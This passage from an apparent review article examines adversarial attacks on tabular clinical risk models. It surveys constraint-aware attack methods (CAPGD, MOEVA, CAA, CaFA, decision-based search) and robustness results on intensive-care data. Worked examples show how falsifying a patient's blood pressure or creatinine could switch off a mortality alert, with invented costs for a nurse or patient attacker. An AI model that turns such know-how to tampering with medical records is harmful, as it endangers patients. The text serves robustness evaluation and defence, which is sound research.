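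Experts also write rules that real people break. A rule that only female patients can be pregnant excludes a transgender man whose record lists him as male. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for attacking neural networks on tabular data, used four "golden" rules as the standard of truth for a bank's customer data. One requires students to be single and no older than 35. It holds for 99.8% of customers, so about one real customer in 500 breaks it.

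Mining the rules from data avoids relying on an expert's memory. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each rule that any observed record breaks.

Suppose a dataset has two yes/no fields, regular dialysis and kidney disease, and only two patients, one with both and one with neither. These records fit the correct rule that dialysis implies kidney disease, but they also fit the rule that kidney disease implies dialysis, which is wrong for most people with kidney disease. Adding a patient with kidney disease but no dialysis would eliminate the false rule, though a single record mistyped to show dialysis without kidney disease would also eliminate the true one.

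Sheatsley and colleagues prove a trade-off between the strictest rules, which amount to memorising the training data, and looser ones, which admit more records that nobody has seen. They chose the loosest rules their method could learn, to model the strongest attacker. Even so, up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks on network-traffic and phishing data broke these rules.

They concluded that such rules make a model harder to attack, but this seems to depend heavily on the attack. Their own attacks, which satisfied the rules, fooled the phishing model on at most 60% of records, while Ben-Tov and colleagues later reached 87.6% with the same kind of rules. So the failure of an attack built for images under plausibility constraints is poor evidence that a model is robust.

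Ben-Tov and colleagues prefer denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. A clinical example would be

not (same patient, and visit 1 before visit 2, and age at visit 1 greater than age at visit 2)

The rule-mining software keeps a rule even if up to 1% of the training data break it, so it doesn't discard a true rule because of a few typing errors. But a disease that affects one patient in 1,000 also falls within that 1%, so a mined rule can exclude everyone who has it.

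They score a set of rules on completeness and soundness. Completeness is the share of real, unaltered records that satisfy every rule. To measure soundness, they take records that pass, deliberately break one golden rule in each, and calculate the share that then fail the mined rules. On the bank data, 100 mined rules gave 99.1% completeness and 7.1% soundness, while about 3.5 million rules gave 14.4% completeness and 100% soundness. The best balance came from 5,000 rules, with 88.3% completeness and 75.1% soundness. Valiant's algorithm produced 51,000 rules, with 99.1% completeness and 7.9% soundness.

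Even the best-balanced set of mined rules excluded more than one real customer in ten and missed a quarter of the deliberate violations. It would probably miss more of a careful attacker's edits, which tend to be less crude than the random values inserted in the test. In a small case study, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to build 11 real phishing pages from their attack's output. Adding the mined rules worked no better than limiting the number of changed fields alone, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of link.

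They used no clinical data, so the rates for hospital records may be quite different. But any study of a clinical prediction model can easily measure completeness by applying its rules to unaltered patient records. If many of those records break the rules, the rules are too strict to define a possible patient.

### Staying close to real patients

Many relations between fields in a health record have no formula. Itzhakev and colleagues handle these by training a regression model to predict each dependent field from all the others. Whenever the attack changes a field, the regression updates the dependent ones. Their intensive-care dataset has 83,978 patients and five dependent fields: BMI (which does have a formula), two diagnosis fields, and the day's highest and lowest blood pressure from an arterial line.

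The method makes a record more coherent but does not guarantee that it is possible. Separate models predict the lowest and highest blood pressure, so the predicted lowest can exceed the predicted highest. Regression also predicts typical values, and real patients vary around them, so a record in which every dependent field is exactly typical might look suspicious.

Itzhakev and colleagues tested the altered records with anomaly detectors trained on real patients, with one detector for each outcome. They compared each record with the patients whose outcome matched the model's new prediction, because a lightly edited record of a dying patient may look ordinary among patients who died but strange among survivors.

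On the intensive-care data, the detectors wrongly flagged 3.8% of real patients. They flagged most of the records from one attack that made large edits. One detector also flagged 60% to 90% of the records from two attacks that made smaller edits, so a record can be caught even when it stays close to the original. The detectors would probably miss more records like the worked patient's, which needs only a slight change in blood pressure.

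He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, try to keep the whole record close to the data. They train a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds it, and their attack changes the compressed numbers instead of the fields. They report an in-distribution success rate:

in-distribution success rate = success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

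On census income data, the fast gradient sign method fooled a neural network on 95.8% of records, but 78.2% of its altered records were outliers. Counting outliers as failures lowers its success rate to 20.8%. The new attack fooled the network on only 51.0% of records, but 16.5% of its altered records were outliers, so its success rate by the same count was higher, at 42.6%.

The approach needs a lot of data. On a set of 1,000 German loan applications, the compressing network rebuilt records poorly, and the new attack's in-distribution rate was 9.4%, compared with 70.4% for projected gradient descent. Many clinical datasets are about that size.

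The in-distribution figures are less reliable than they look. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of records that both succeed and fit in only if success is unrelated to being an outlier. If half of the records succeed and half are outliers, the formula gives 25%, but the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. He et al. also judge outliers with the same compressing network that generates their attack, which probably favours the attack. Their printed formula compares the Mahalanobis distance, instead of its square, with the statistical cut-off. If their code does the same, the test is much more lenient than the stated 5% level.

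### Three ways to measure a small change

Plausibility constraints limit which records an attacker can use, and a perturbation budget limits how far the altered record may be from the original. Of the 53 reviewed studies, 34 used a geometric distance or a count of changed fields as part of the attack's objective. Dyrmishi and colleagues think they did so mainly because image attacks already work this way and no standard alternative exists.

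Distance is a poor measure of believability for categorical fields. He and colleagues point out that switching between any two categories moves the encoded record by the same amount. Changing a health rating from "good" to "fair" therefore moves the record as far as changing it from "good" to "poor", and both move it much farther than a typical change to a laboratory value.

Counting changed fields avoids the problem of fields having different scales but doesn't limit the size of each change. It also penalizes attacks that keep derived fields consistent, because updating BMI to match a new weight counts as a second change.

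Ben-Tov and colleagues combine the two. They limit the change in each numerical field to 1/30 of its range in the data, then try to change as few fields as possible. Even without using the mined rules, this attack produced more records that both fooled a standard neural network and satisfied those rules than earlier attacks did, presumably because changing fewer fields breaks fewer relations between them. But one extreme patient can widen a field's range, and with it the allowed change. If creatinine in a dataset runs from 0.2 to 20 mg/dL, 1/30 of the range is 0.66 mg/dL. That would allow the example patient's raised creatinine of 1.60 to become 0.94, which is normal.

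Kireev and colleagues argue that the budget should be the attacker's cost, because an attacker does not care whether a change is small if it is cheap and it works. In their version, the attacker looks for a feasible record x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ y and c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) ≤ ε

Here F is the model's decision, y is the true label, and cᵢ is the cost of changing field i. The cost can depend on the direction of the change. For instance, adding a false diagnosis may be easier than deleting one that another doctor entered.

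Under the condition in the previous section, an attack is profitable if the gain g minus the cost is at least τ. If the gain for a given record doesn't depend on how the attacker edits it, this condition becomes c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so each record has its own budget. A false claim for an expensive operation justifies more effort than one for a blood test. If nobody gains from turning off a ward alert, there is no budget for even a small edit.

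The worked example shows how much the choice matters. Each edit in the table lowers the patient's predicted risk of death from 21.8% to below the 20% alert threshold. The costs are invented and include the risk of getting caught.

| Edit | New risk | Largest change | Fields changed | Cost to a nurse | Cost to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure from 104 to 109 | 19.7% | 0.25 SD | 1 | $5 | Not possible |
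| Systolic pressure from 104 to 106 and creatinine from 1.60 to 1.53 | 19.9% | 0.14 SD | 2 | $505 | Not possible |
| Smoking from "yes" to "no" | 17.1% | 1 as a 0-or-1 field, or 2.5 SD if 20% of patients smoke | 1 | $20 | $1 |

The two-field edit is the smallest by distance, although it changes the most fields. The smoking and pressure edits each change one field, and the smoking edit is the largest by distance. The pressure edit is the easiest for the nurse, because entering a false creatinine value requires access to the laboratory's system. The patient can make only the smoking edit. A distance limit of 0.2 SD would permit only the two-field edit, which neither attacker would choose.

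An attacker's costs are hard to estimate, and adding them up field by field assumes that one false entry doesn't make the next one easier. Once the nurse has broken into the laboratory's system, a second false result adds almost nothing to the cost. Kireev and colleagues note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher costs. Their experiments used fraud, home-loan and social-media data. A hospital would need separate estimates for each attacker in the previous section's table.

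### Whether the correct answer changes too

The standard definition of an adversarial example compares the model's output on the altered record with the original patient's label. Whether this is the right comparison depends on what the edit means. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. If f is the model and c(x) is the correct answer for record x, they are:

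- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)

The three definitions agree if the model was right about the original record and the edit is too small to change the correct answer. Both assumptions are often reasonable for photographs, but in health records changing a single field can change the correct answer. Without these assumptions, the definitions can give very different results, as Diochnos and colleagues showed for simple models that answer "yes" only if every field on a list is "yes".

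Suppose someone changes only the recorded creatinine of the patient in the worked example, from 1.60 to 1.48. The patient's kidneys are no better, so the correct answer is still the one for 1.60. But the score falls to just under 20%, and the alert turns off for a patient who should have one. This case fits the corrupted-instance definition.

The model may still have learned the risks correctly, since the risk among real patients who match the altered record may well be just under 20%. Even a model that estimated every risk perfectly would make the same mistake, because it would receive the same false number. A high success rate with falsified records therefore shows how much a model relies on fields that someone can falsify, and protecting the laboratory's data may help more than retraining the model.

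An experiment on falsified records needs the original patients' outcomes, which any labelled dataset contains, and a list of the fields the attacker can falsify. Blood group belongs on that list if the attacker can type it in, even though a real patient's blood group doesn't change. Keeping the original outcome for a falsified record is an approximation, because a false value can change the patient's treatment and therefore the outcome.

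If the altered record describes a different patient, whose creatinine really is 1.48, the lower score is probably correct. The error-region definition fits this case, but it requires a new correct label for every altered record. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually don't have these labels, and uses the corrupted-instance definition instead.

New labels are especially hard to get for risk models because outcomes depend partly on chance. Whether one patient survives cannot show whether 21.8% or 19.7% was the better estimate. Researchers would need about 1,500 similar patients for the gap between those two figures to be twice the standard error. They could ask clinicians to judge the altered records, but clinicians would struggle to distinguish such similar risks. If an altered record resembles no real patient, researchers have no group to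 compare it with.

Measuring prediction change requires no labels. It suits a developer who wants to know how often small measurement errors would turn an alert on or off. It is an unreliable measure of mistakes because it counts a change from a wrong answer to a right one as a failure.

Only six of the 53 reviewed studies try to ensure that altering a record doesn't change its correct label. Sheatsley and colleagues, for example, allow only values that occur in records with the same label. In a clinical dataset, this rule would allow the record of a patient who died to be given any creatinine value found in at least one patient who died. That range probably includes most survivors' values too.

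Kireev and colleagues reject the requirement, asking only that an attack be feasible, affordable and successful. This makes sense for fraud, where the attacker only wants the payment. It is less convincing when people can change a recorded value by changing their own health or behaviour. Someone who gives up smoking to qualify for an operation has made an effort to get a better score, but the score is correct. A patient who takes a blood-pressure tablet only on the day of a check-up is a harder case, because the reading is accurate but a poor guide to long-term risk.

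The choice of definition also determines whether a study can detect a model that reacts too little. Suppose a patient's creatinine actually rises from 1.6 to 4 mg/dL and the model still predicts a low risk. If that prediction was correct before the rise, the model counts as robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, and its unchanged prediction counts as a mistake only under the error-region definition.

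## How attacks search for believable records

The simplest way to look for a believable adversarial example is to run an ordinary attack and discard any altered record that breaks a rule. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, tried this with projected gradient descent (PGD) against two neural networks. One network screened loan applications, and the other detected traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. PGD fooled the loan network on 22.2% of records and the botnet network on 100%, but none of the altered records satisfied all the rules.

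Repairing the records afterwards didn't work either. Simonetto and colleagues passed PGD's output to a mathematical solver, which looked for a nearby record that satisfied every rule. The solver found such a record for all the botnet records and 2.4% of the loan records, but the networks classified every repaired record correctly.

More successful attacks account for the rules during the search, or make so few edits that little needs repairing. Most tests of these attacks used credit, phishing and network-traffic data, so the success rates may not carry over to hospital records.

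### Gradient steps with a penalty and a repair

Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in the same 2021 paper, turns every rule into a penalty that is zero when a record satisfies the rule. For a rule a ≤ b, the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for a = b it is |a − b|. CPGD adds the penalties of two rules if both must hold, and uses the smaller penalty if only one has to hold.

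Suppose the patient's record in the worked example also includes chloride (100), bicarbonate (24) and the anion gap, which is 134 − 100 − 24 = 10. If an attack raises sodium to 135 but leaves the recorded gap at 10, the gap should now be 11, so the penalty is |10 − 11| = 1.

The attacker needs the model's parameters, the list of rules, the fields that may change and a budget. Each round follows the gradient of the model's loss minus the total penalty:

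xᵗ⁺¹ = R( Π( xᵗ + ηₜ ∇[ J(θ, xᵗ, y) − Σᵢ penalty(xᵗ, ωᵢ) ] ) )

Here ωᵢ is rule i, ηₜ is the step size in round t, and Π moves the record back inside the budget, as in PGD. The repair R then fixes what a gradient cannot handle, such as a field that must be a whole number. CPGD stops after a fixed number of rounds.

The gradient-based attack produced valid adversarial examples for only 9.85% of the loans and none of the botnet records. Simonetto and colleagues attribute the botnet result to the number of rules in that data. Each of the 360 rules relating its fields adds a term to the gradient, and these terms can point in opposite directions.

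Another weakness of CPGD is its step size. The attack divides its run into seven stages and cuts the step size tenfold after each one, whether or not the search is making progress. If every step uses its full length, the first stage accounts for 90% of the distance the attack can move a record.

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy replaced this schedule in a new version called CAPGD. The step starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent rounds raised the objective, or if the best value so far has stalled. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one, which helps the search continue in a direction that has raised the objective. The repair recalculates derived fields in every round, so changing sodium to 135 would change the anion gap to 11. CAPGD runs once from the original record and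 once from a random point inside the budget, in case the first run gets stuck among invalid records.

These changes made the attack much more effective against one network. The network correctly classified 68.3% of the loan applications it should reject, both before any attack and after CPGD. After CAPGD, with the same rules and budget, it correctly classified 0.2%.

A newer repair method uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy records into realistic ones. The method in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues, 2025) alternates a few PGD steps with a few diffusion steps, each time moving the record closer to satisfying the rules. It requires rules with usable gradients, and it can produce a poor result if the record starts too far from real data.

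### Genetic search over several goals

MOEVA, the other attack from the 2021 paper, uses no gradients, so it works on decision trees as well as neural networks. It needs the list of rules and the predicted probability for any record it submits, but not the model's parameters.

The search starts with many copies of the original record, which already satisfies the rules. In each generation, the attack combines fields from pairs of records, then randomly changes some of the fields that it may alter. It gives each resulting record three scores, all of which it tries to lower:

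- g₁: the probability the model assigns to the class the attacker wants to avoid
- g₂: the distance from the original record
- g₃: the total penalty for broken rules

The attack keeps a record unless another is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. Suppose one valid record lowers the example patient's risk to 19% with large edits, and another lowers it to 21% with small edits. The attack keeps both, although only the first turns off the alert, and later generations can combine them.

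The search ends after a set number of generations. A record counts as a success if g₁ is below the decision threshold, g₂ is within the budget and g₃ is zero. A clinician who sees a risk score after each edit has the access this search needs, but 100 generations of only 20 records would take 2,000 queries, far too many to enter by hand.

MOEVA succeeded on 97.5% of the loans and 100% of the botnet records, while PGD found nothing valid on the same data. Against random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, MOEVA's success rate ranged from 5.4% to 41.5% across four finance and security datasets.

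*Constrained Adaptive Attack* combines the two methods into an attack of the same name (CAA). CAA runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA on those where CAPGD failed. This order saves time because CAPGD takes seconds, while MOEVA often takes more than a minute. CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

The combined attack, CAA, also finds more records that fool the model. Across four datasets and five network designs, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records that the other attacks in the comparison missed, and MOEVA did so on another 953. One of the datasets contains intensive-care records, and CAA lowered accuracy on it for all five designs.

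### Changing the record first and fixing it with a logic solver

CaFA, a three-stage attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues based on mined rules, keeps the search and the repair separate. The attacker needs the model's parameters and a sample of similar data for mining the rules.

1. A version of PGD called TabPGD changes the record. It scales each numerical step to the field's range and rounds whole-number fields. For a categorical field, it adds up the gradients from all rounds so far and picks the category with the largest total. It stops as soon as the model makes a mistake, or after 100 rounds.
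2. The attack reruns TabPGD up to 30 times to reduce the number of changed fields. After each run, it scores field i with gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient, δᵢ is the change and Rᵢ is the field's range. The field with the lowest score contributes least, so the attack freezes it at its original value. This stage ends when further freezing brings no improvement or the runs are used up.
3. If the record still breaks a mined rule, the attack frees a few fields, holds the rest fixed and asks a logic solver called Z3 for values that satisfy every rule. It frees the least constrained fields first and uses binary search to find the smallest number that works, up to half of all fields.

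A record produced by the solver always satisfies the mined rules, but it may no longer cause a wrong prediction. The solver checks only the rules, so it can undo the edit that caused the error. This happened when Simonetto and colleagues combined PGD with a solver. CaFA mostly avoids the problem by changing few fields, which leaves the solver less to repair.

### Searching with only the model's decisions

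Attackers who see only a model's decision, such as whether a ward alert turns on or an insurer pays a claim, can still search using decision-based attacks. These attacks start from a record that the model already puts in the other class and move it towards the original as long as the decision stays changed.

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for records with both numerical and categorical fields. The attack first makes random edits of growing size until the model's decision changes (expansion). It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the last record with the original decision and the first with a changed one, until the two records are close together (bisection). Finally, it moves one field at a time back towards its original value, keeps each move that preserves the changed decision, and rounds or snaps every value to a permitted one.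 It stops when no field can move further or the record is close enough to the original.

The table shows a simplified search on the patient from the worked example. The attacker can edit pressure, creatinine and sodium but sees only whether the alert is on. Expansion uses the average patient's values instead of random ones. In each of the last three rows, the attacker tries to restore one field in a single move.

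| Step | Pressure | Creatinine | Sodium | Anion gap | Alert | Risk (hidden from the attacker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 104 | 1.60 | 134 | 10 | On | 21.8% |
| Expansion | 120 | 1.20 | 138 | 14 | Off | 9.2% |
| Bisection, halfway | 112 | 1.40 | 136 | 12 | Off | 14.4% |
| Bisection, a quarter of the way | 108 | 1.50 | 135 | 11 | Off | 17.8% |
| Bisection, an eighth of the way, sodium rounded down | 106 | 1.55 | 134 | 10 | On | 20.2% |
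| Restore sodium | 108 | 1.50 | 134 | 10 | Off, so keep | 18.7% |
| Restore creatinine | 108 | 1.60 | 134 | 10 | On, so reject | 20.1% |
| Restore pressure | 104 | 1.50 | 134 | 10 | On, so reject | 20.3% |

After seven queries, the attacker has a valid record with a pressure of 108 and a creatinine of 1.50. The search missed the easier edit of raising pressure alone to 109, because after bisection it only moved fields back towards their original values. A decision-based attack can therefore succeed and still overestimate the change needed.

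Kazoom and colleagues say their attack needs only labels, but it also ranks fields by SHAP values, which estimate how much each field contributed to a prediction. An attacker would need to see the model's explanations or make many more queries to get these values.

They report success rates above 95% on five non-clinical datasets, but two of these are poor evidence that the models made mistakes. One contains finished games of tic-tac-toe and the other describes weights on a balance, and in both the fields fully determine the correct answer. An attack that changes a square on the board may change who won, in which case the model's new output is right.

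HopSkipJump, an older decision-based attack built for images, also estimates which direction to move in. After bisection, it submits random records near the boundary, uses the model's decisions to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, takes a step and bisects again. It stops after a set number of rounds.

| Attack | Access to the model | Other inputs | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPGD, CAPGD | Parameters | Rules, editable fields, budget | After a set number of rounds |
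| MOEVA | Predicted probabilities | Rules, editable fields, budget | After a set number of generations |
| CAA | Parameters | Same as CAPGD and MOEVA | After CAPGD succeeds, otherwise after MOEVA |
| CaFA | Parameters | Sample data for mining rules, field types and ranges, budget | When the solver returns a record or has no more fields to free |
| Decision-based search | Decisions only | Permitted values for each field | When no field can move closer to the original, or after a set number of rounds |

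### How a weak search makes a model look safe

A failed attack can mean that no adversarial example exists within the budget, or that the search missed one. A robust accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* shows, in its botnet results, how much a gradient-only test can overestimate robustness. CAPGD left the accuracy of all five network designs unchanged, so a test using only gradients would have made them all look robust. MOEVA then reduced the accuracy of one design from 96.1% to zero. Another still had a robust accuracy of 94.0% after MOEVA's default search, but this fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled the number of generations to 200, and to zero with 1,000 generations. Two designs withstood even the longest search, which may mean that they are robust or only that the attack was too weak.

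A badly chosen step size can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, a study of phishing and network-traffic data, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that PGD did less damage to a neural network than the single-step fast gradient sign method. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 standard deviations (SD), with budgets of up to 0.30 SD. They attribute the result to the way PGD pulls records back inside small budgets, but the step size is a simpler explanation. Ten such steps can move a field by at most 0.10 SD, so PGD could not use the full budget when it was larger than that. With steps of 0.05 SD or more, PGD became the stronger attack.

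Boosted trees and random forests are especially easy to misjudge, because their prediction surfaces are flat between jumps. ZOO, an attack for models whose parameters are hidden, estimates the gradient by changing one field at a time by a tiny amount δ:

slope of field j ≈ (J(x with δ added to field j) − J(x)) / δ

A tiny change in a feature's value rarely crosses a tree's threshold, so the estimated slope is usually zero and the attack's next step is close to random.

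Rajhans and Khawarev measured this with a robustness index, a model's accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30 SD. On phishing data, the boosted-tree model XGBoost had an index of 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as its ordinary accuracy of 0.981. Under Square Attack, which changes random groups of fields by larger amounts and keeps any change that raises the model's error, the index was 0.362. Under HopSkipJump, it was 0.653.

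ZOO used about 980 queries per record at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack, so it didn't fail for lack of queries. In a separate test, giving ZOO ten times as many steps left the index unchanged at 0.920.

Attacks that don't use gradients can still be weak. Against a random forest on network traffic, HopSkipJump gave an index of 0.844 and Square Attack 0.184. A hospital that tested a boosted-tree model with only one of these attacks could easily get a reassuring result that is weak evidence of the model's robustness.

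None of the attacks in the study enforced the relations between fields, so some of the records behind even the lower figure of 0.362 probably couldn't exist. The true index for a realistic attacker could be higher than that, but ZOO's 0.980 isn't evidence that it is. The figures also come from single runs on 300 records or fewer.

Researchers often run a gradient-free attack alongside a gradient-based one to catch this kind of failure. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did so on images in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, but they attacked their tabular data only with CaFA. There is therefore less support on tabular data for their finding that kernel machines, which predict from a new record's similarity to past ones, are more robust than neural networks.

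### Why ignoring constraints can overstate robustness

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) conclude in *Tabular Bench* that attacks which ignore plausibility constraints overstate a model's robustness. This is surprising because constraints leave an attacker fewer records to choose from, so enforcing them should make a model look more robust. Their benchmark covers more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, one of them from intensive care.

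The likely explanation is how they count invalid records. The benchmark assumes that a working system has a monitor that quarantines any record that breaks a rule, so it treats an invalid record as a failed attack. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* applies the same rule in its own tests, counting an invalid record as correctly classified. An attack that ignores constraints may find many records that fool the model, but none of them count if they are all invalid. Because the attack doesn't search specifically for valid records, it can miss one that would also have worked.

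Three versions of robust accuracy make the relationship clear. Let U be the figure for an unconstrained attack when every wrong prediction counts. Let C be the figure for an attack that searches only valid records. Let D be the figure for an unconstrained attack after invalid records have been discarded. If the searches are thorough and share the same budget,

U ≤ C ≤ D

U is the lowest because the unconstrained attack can use every valid record and many invalid ones. D is the highest because the constrained attack can also use any valid record that the unconstrained attack happens to find. It can be true both that constraints make attacks harder and that ignoring constraints overstates robustness, because the first claim is based on comparing U with C and the second on comparing D with C.

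The 2021 botnet results are an extreme case. PGD fooled the network on every record, so U was 0%, but none of the altered records was valid, so D was 100%. MOEVA found a valid adversarial example for every record, so C was 0%. Discarding PGD's invalid records had therefore hidden the network's vulnerability.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, November 2026) compared decision-based attacks and found the same pattern in a boosted-tree model (CatBoost) that detects network intrusions. The test used 1,000 records with two numerical and two categorical fields. Unconstrained HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of predictions, but it entered values as high as 247,739 in fields that must be 0 or 1. A constrained version, which rounded values in whole-number fields and kept exactly one category active, changed 42.9%.

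Silva and colleagues then weighted each result by how far the altered records were from the originals. This left the constrained figure at 42.9% but cut the unconstrained one from 81.8% to 0.12%. The 0.12% is the original 81.8% multiplied by a weight of about 0.0014, not a count of valid records. In terms of unchanged predictions, the three figures are 18.2% for U, 57.1% for C and 99.9% for D.

They also combine several measures into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 73 against unconstrained attacks and 13 against constrained ones. Most of that gap comes from an extra attack in the constrained group, not from the constraints themselves. This attack was designed for tabular data and changed 89.2% of predictions on its own. Without it, the same formula gives a constrained score of about 56. If every wrong prediction counted in full, the model would score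 about 12 against unconstrained attacks instead of 73.

The comparison is also a weak test of plausibility, because the constrained attacks checked each field separately and only after the search had finished. A record could pass these checks even if two of its fields contradicted each other.

In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones among networks with ordinary training. Correcting the result of an unconstrained attack by a fixed amount therefore can't show how a model would perform under a constrained one. A developer who chose a model on the unconstrained figure could pick one of the weaker models against constrained attacks.

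An unconstrained attack gives a useful pessimistic bound if every wrong prediction counts, the budget and editable fields allow everything a real attacker could do, and the search cannot miss an adversarial example. For a linear score, simple arithmetic will find an adversarial example if one exists. The worked patient's alert turns off only if the budget lets pressure, creatinine and sodium each change by at least 0.089 SD, so no record within a budget of 0.08 SD, valid or not, turns it off.

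With a budget of 0.09 SD, an unconstrained attack turns the alert off. If the attack can use only permitted values, its best record (105, 1.56 and 134) still has a risk of 20.7%, so the alert stays on. The unconstrained result therefore overstates the model's vulnerability at this budget.

Such a simple calculation is rarely possible for neural networks and large tree ensembles, and a search that can miss adversarial examples cannot guarantee that none exist. On the 2021 loan data, unconstrained PGD fooled the network on 22.2% of records, while MOEVA fooled it on 97.5% using valid altered records. Testing with PGD alone would have made the network look far safer than it was, even if wrong predictions on invalid records were counted.

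Whether invalid records should count also depends on the hospital's software. If the software rejects a sodium of 134.4 or a mismatched anion gap, invalid records should not count. If it doesn't check the values it receives, an invalid record can still change a patient's score. The liver waiting list in the Houston case reportedly accepted a record that listed a toddler's weight as 300 pounds.

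## Results on single-row patient records

Researchers have used loan, phishing and network-traffic data to test most of the attacks in the previous section, but have tried only a few on patient records. Much of the clinical evidence comes from WiDS (Women in Data Science), a 2020 competition dataset with one row for each of 91,713 intensive-care patients.

### Hiding deaths in intensive-care data

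Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network to predict from a row's 186 fields whether the patient would survive. They then ran CAA, which tries a gradient attack first and a genetic search wherever that fails.

In the dataset, 8.6% of patients died. The attack altered only the records of patients whose deaths the network had correctly predicted. The accuracy in these results is therefore sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model detects. A successful attack makes a dying patient look likely to survive. The results don't show how easily an attack could make a stable patient look close to death, which is what a doctor trying to secure an intensive-care bed would want.

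TabNet, which chooses fields to consider in several steps, was the most sensitive network and also the easiest to fool. It detected 79.7% of deaths when records were unaltered and 5.3% under attack, so it missed 93% of the deaths it had detected before. STG, which learns to ignore some fields altogether, fell from 77.6% to 63.8%, missing 18% of the deaths it had detected before. Both networks select fields, so selection alone can't explain the difference.

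CPGD, the predecessor of CAA's gradient stage, exposed almost none of this weakness. It lowered TabNet's sensitivity to 76.0% and that of the other four networks by less than one point. The newer gradient stage, CAPGD, lowered TabNet's to 10.2% without the genetic search. It also did more damage than the genetic search on all five networks, the reverse of the botnet result. Simonetto and colleagues found that CAPGD gets weaker as the number of rules relating fields increases, and WiDS has only 30 such rules, compared with 360 for the botnet data.

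The attack's budget was a straight-line distance of 0.5. If every field is scaled to run from 0 to 1, this lets one field move by half its range, or 25 fields by a tenth of theirs. Switching a yes/no field would require a distance of 1.0, so on that scale the attack could alter only measurements. With a budget of 0.25, TabNet still detected 29.4% of deaths and STG 70.3%. With a budget of 1.0, they detected 1.9% and 50.2%.

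At ten times the original budget, none of the five networks detected more than 8.4% of deaths, but TabNet's detection rate rose from 1.9% to 5.2%. A thorough search could not produce that rise, because every record within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. The attack must have missed some adversarial examples, so these figures are upper limits on the networks' robustness.

CAA also enforced permitted types and ranges, and it can hold chosen fields fixed. All 30 rules relating fields to each other are linear. A linear rule can require the day's lowest blood pressure to be no higher than its highest, but it cannot require BMI to match height and weight. Simonetto and colleagues give the number of editable fields for their botnet data, but their description of WiDS omits it. The omission matters because an attacker may be unable to change many intensive-care fields, as Itzhakev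 and colleagues' expert judged.

CAA's altered records did not have to pass an anomaly detector. Itzhakev and colleagues trained such detectors on data from intensive-care patients, and one caught most of the altered records from two attacks that made fairly small edits. A hospital that screened incoming records this way might stop many of the attacks counted as successes on WiDS, but an attacker who knew about the detector could search for records that pass it.

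### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran CAA on WiDS again with the same budget. They added XGBoost, a random forest and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which both predate the TabPFN-3 line. Each foundation model received a table of up to 10,000 past patients. The attacker knew the model's parameters and this table but could alter only the new patient's record.

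They list 31 linear rules for WiDS instead of 30, but the difference hardly matters after full CAA, where their results for the five original networks were within 0.2 points of the earlier ones. After the gradient stage alone, TabNet detected 7.9% of deaths instead of 10.2%, and the other four networks differed by less than one point. The table uses the earlier figures for those networks.

| Model | Deaths detected, unaltered records | After the gradient stage | After full CAA | Share of detected deaths hidden |
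|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 77.6% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 18% |
| RLN | 77.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 21% |
| VIME | 72.3% | 51.4% | 50.3% | 30% |
| TabTransformer | 75.5% | 48.0% | 45.9% | 39% |
| XGBoost | 80.4% | Not applicable | 35.7% | 56% |
| TabPFNv2 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% | 56% |
| TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 60% |
| Random forest | 49.3% | Not applicable | 11.0% | 78% |
| TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 93% |

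Djilani and colleagues conclude from their finance, phishing and intensive-care data that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. This holds on WiDS, where four of the five specialised networks did much better than the foundation models at still detecting, under attack, the deaths they had detected before. But XGBoost and the foundation models differed little in vulnerability.

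XGBoost may be less robust than the table suggests. The gradient stage can't attack trees, so XGBoost was attacked only with the genetic search, which was the less effective stage on all five networks. The foundation models' figures are probably too high as well. For TabPFNv2, the genetic search cut sensitivity by another 18 points after the gradient stage, and both foundation models detected fewer deaths when Djilani and colleagues ran the search for more generations.

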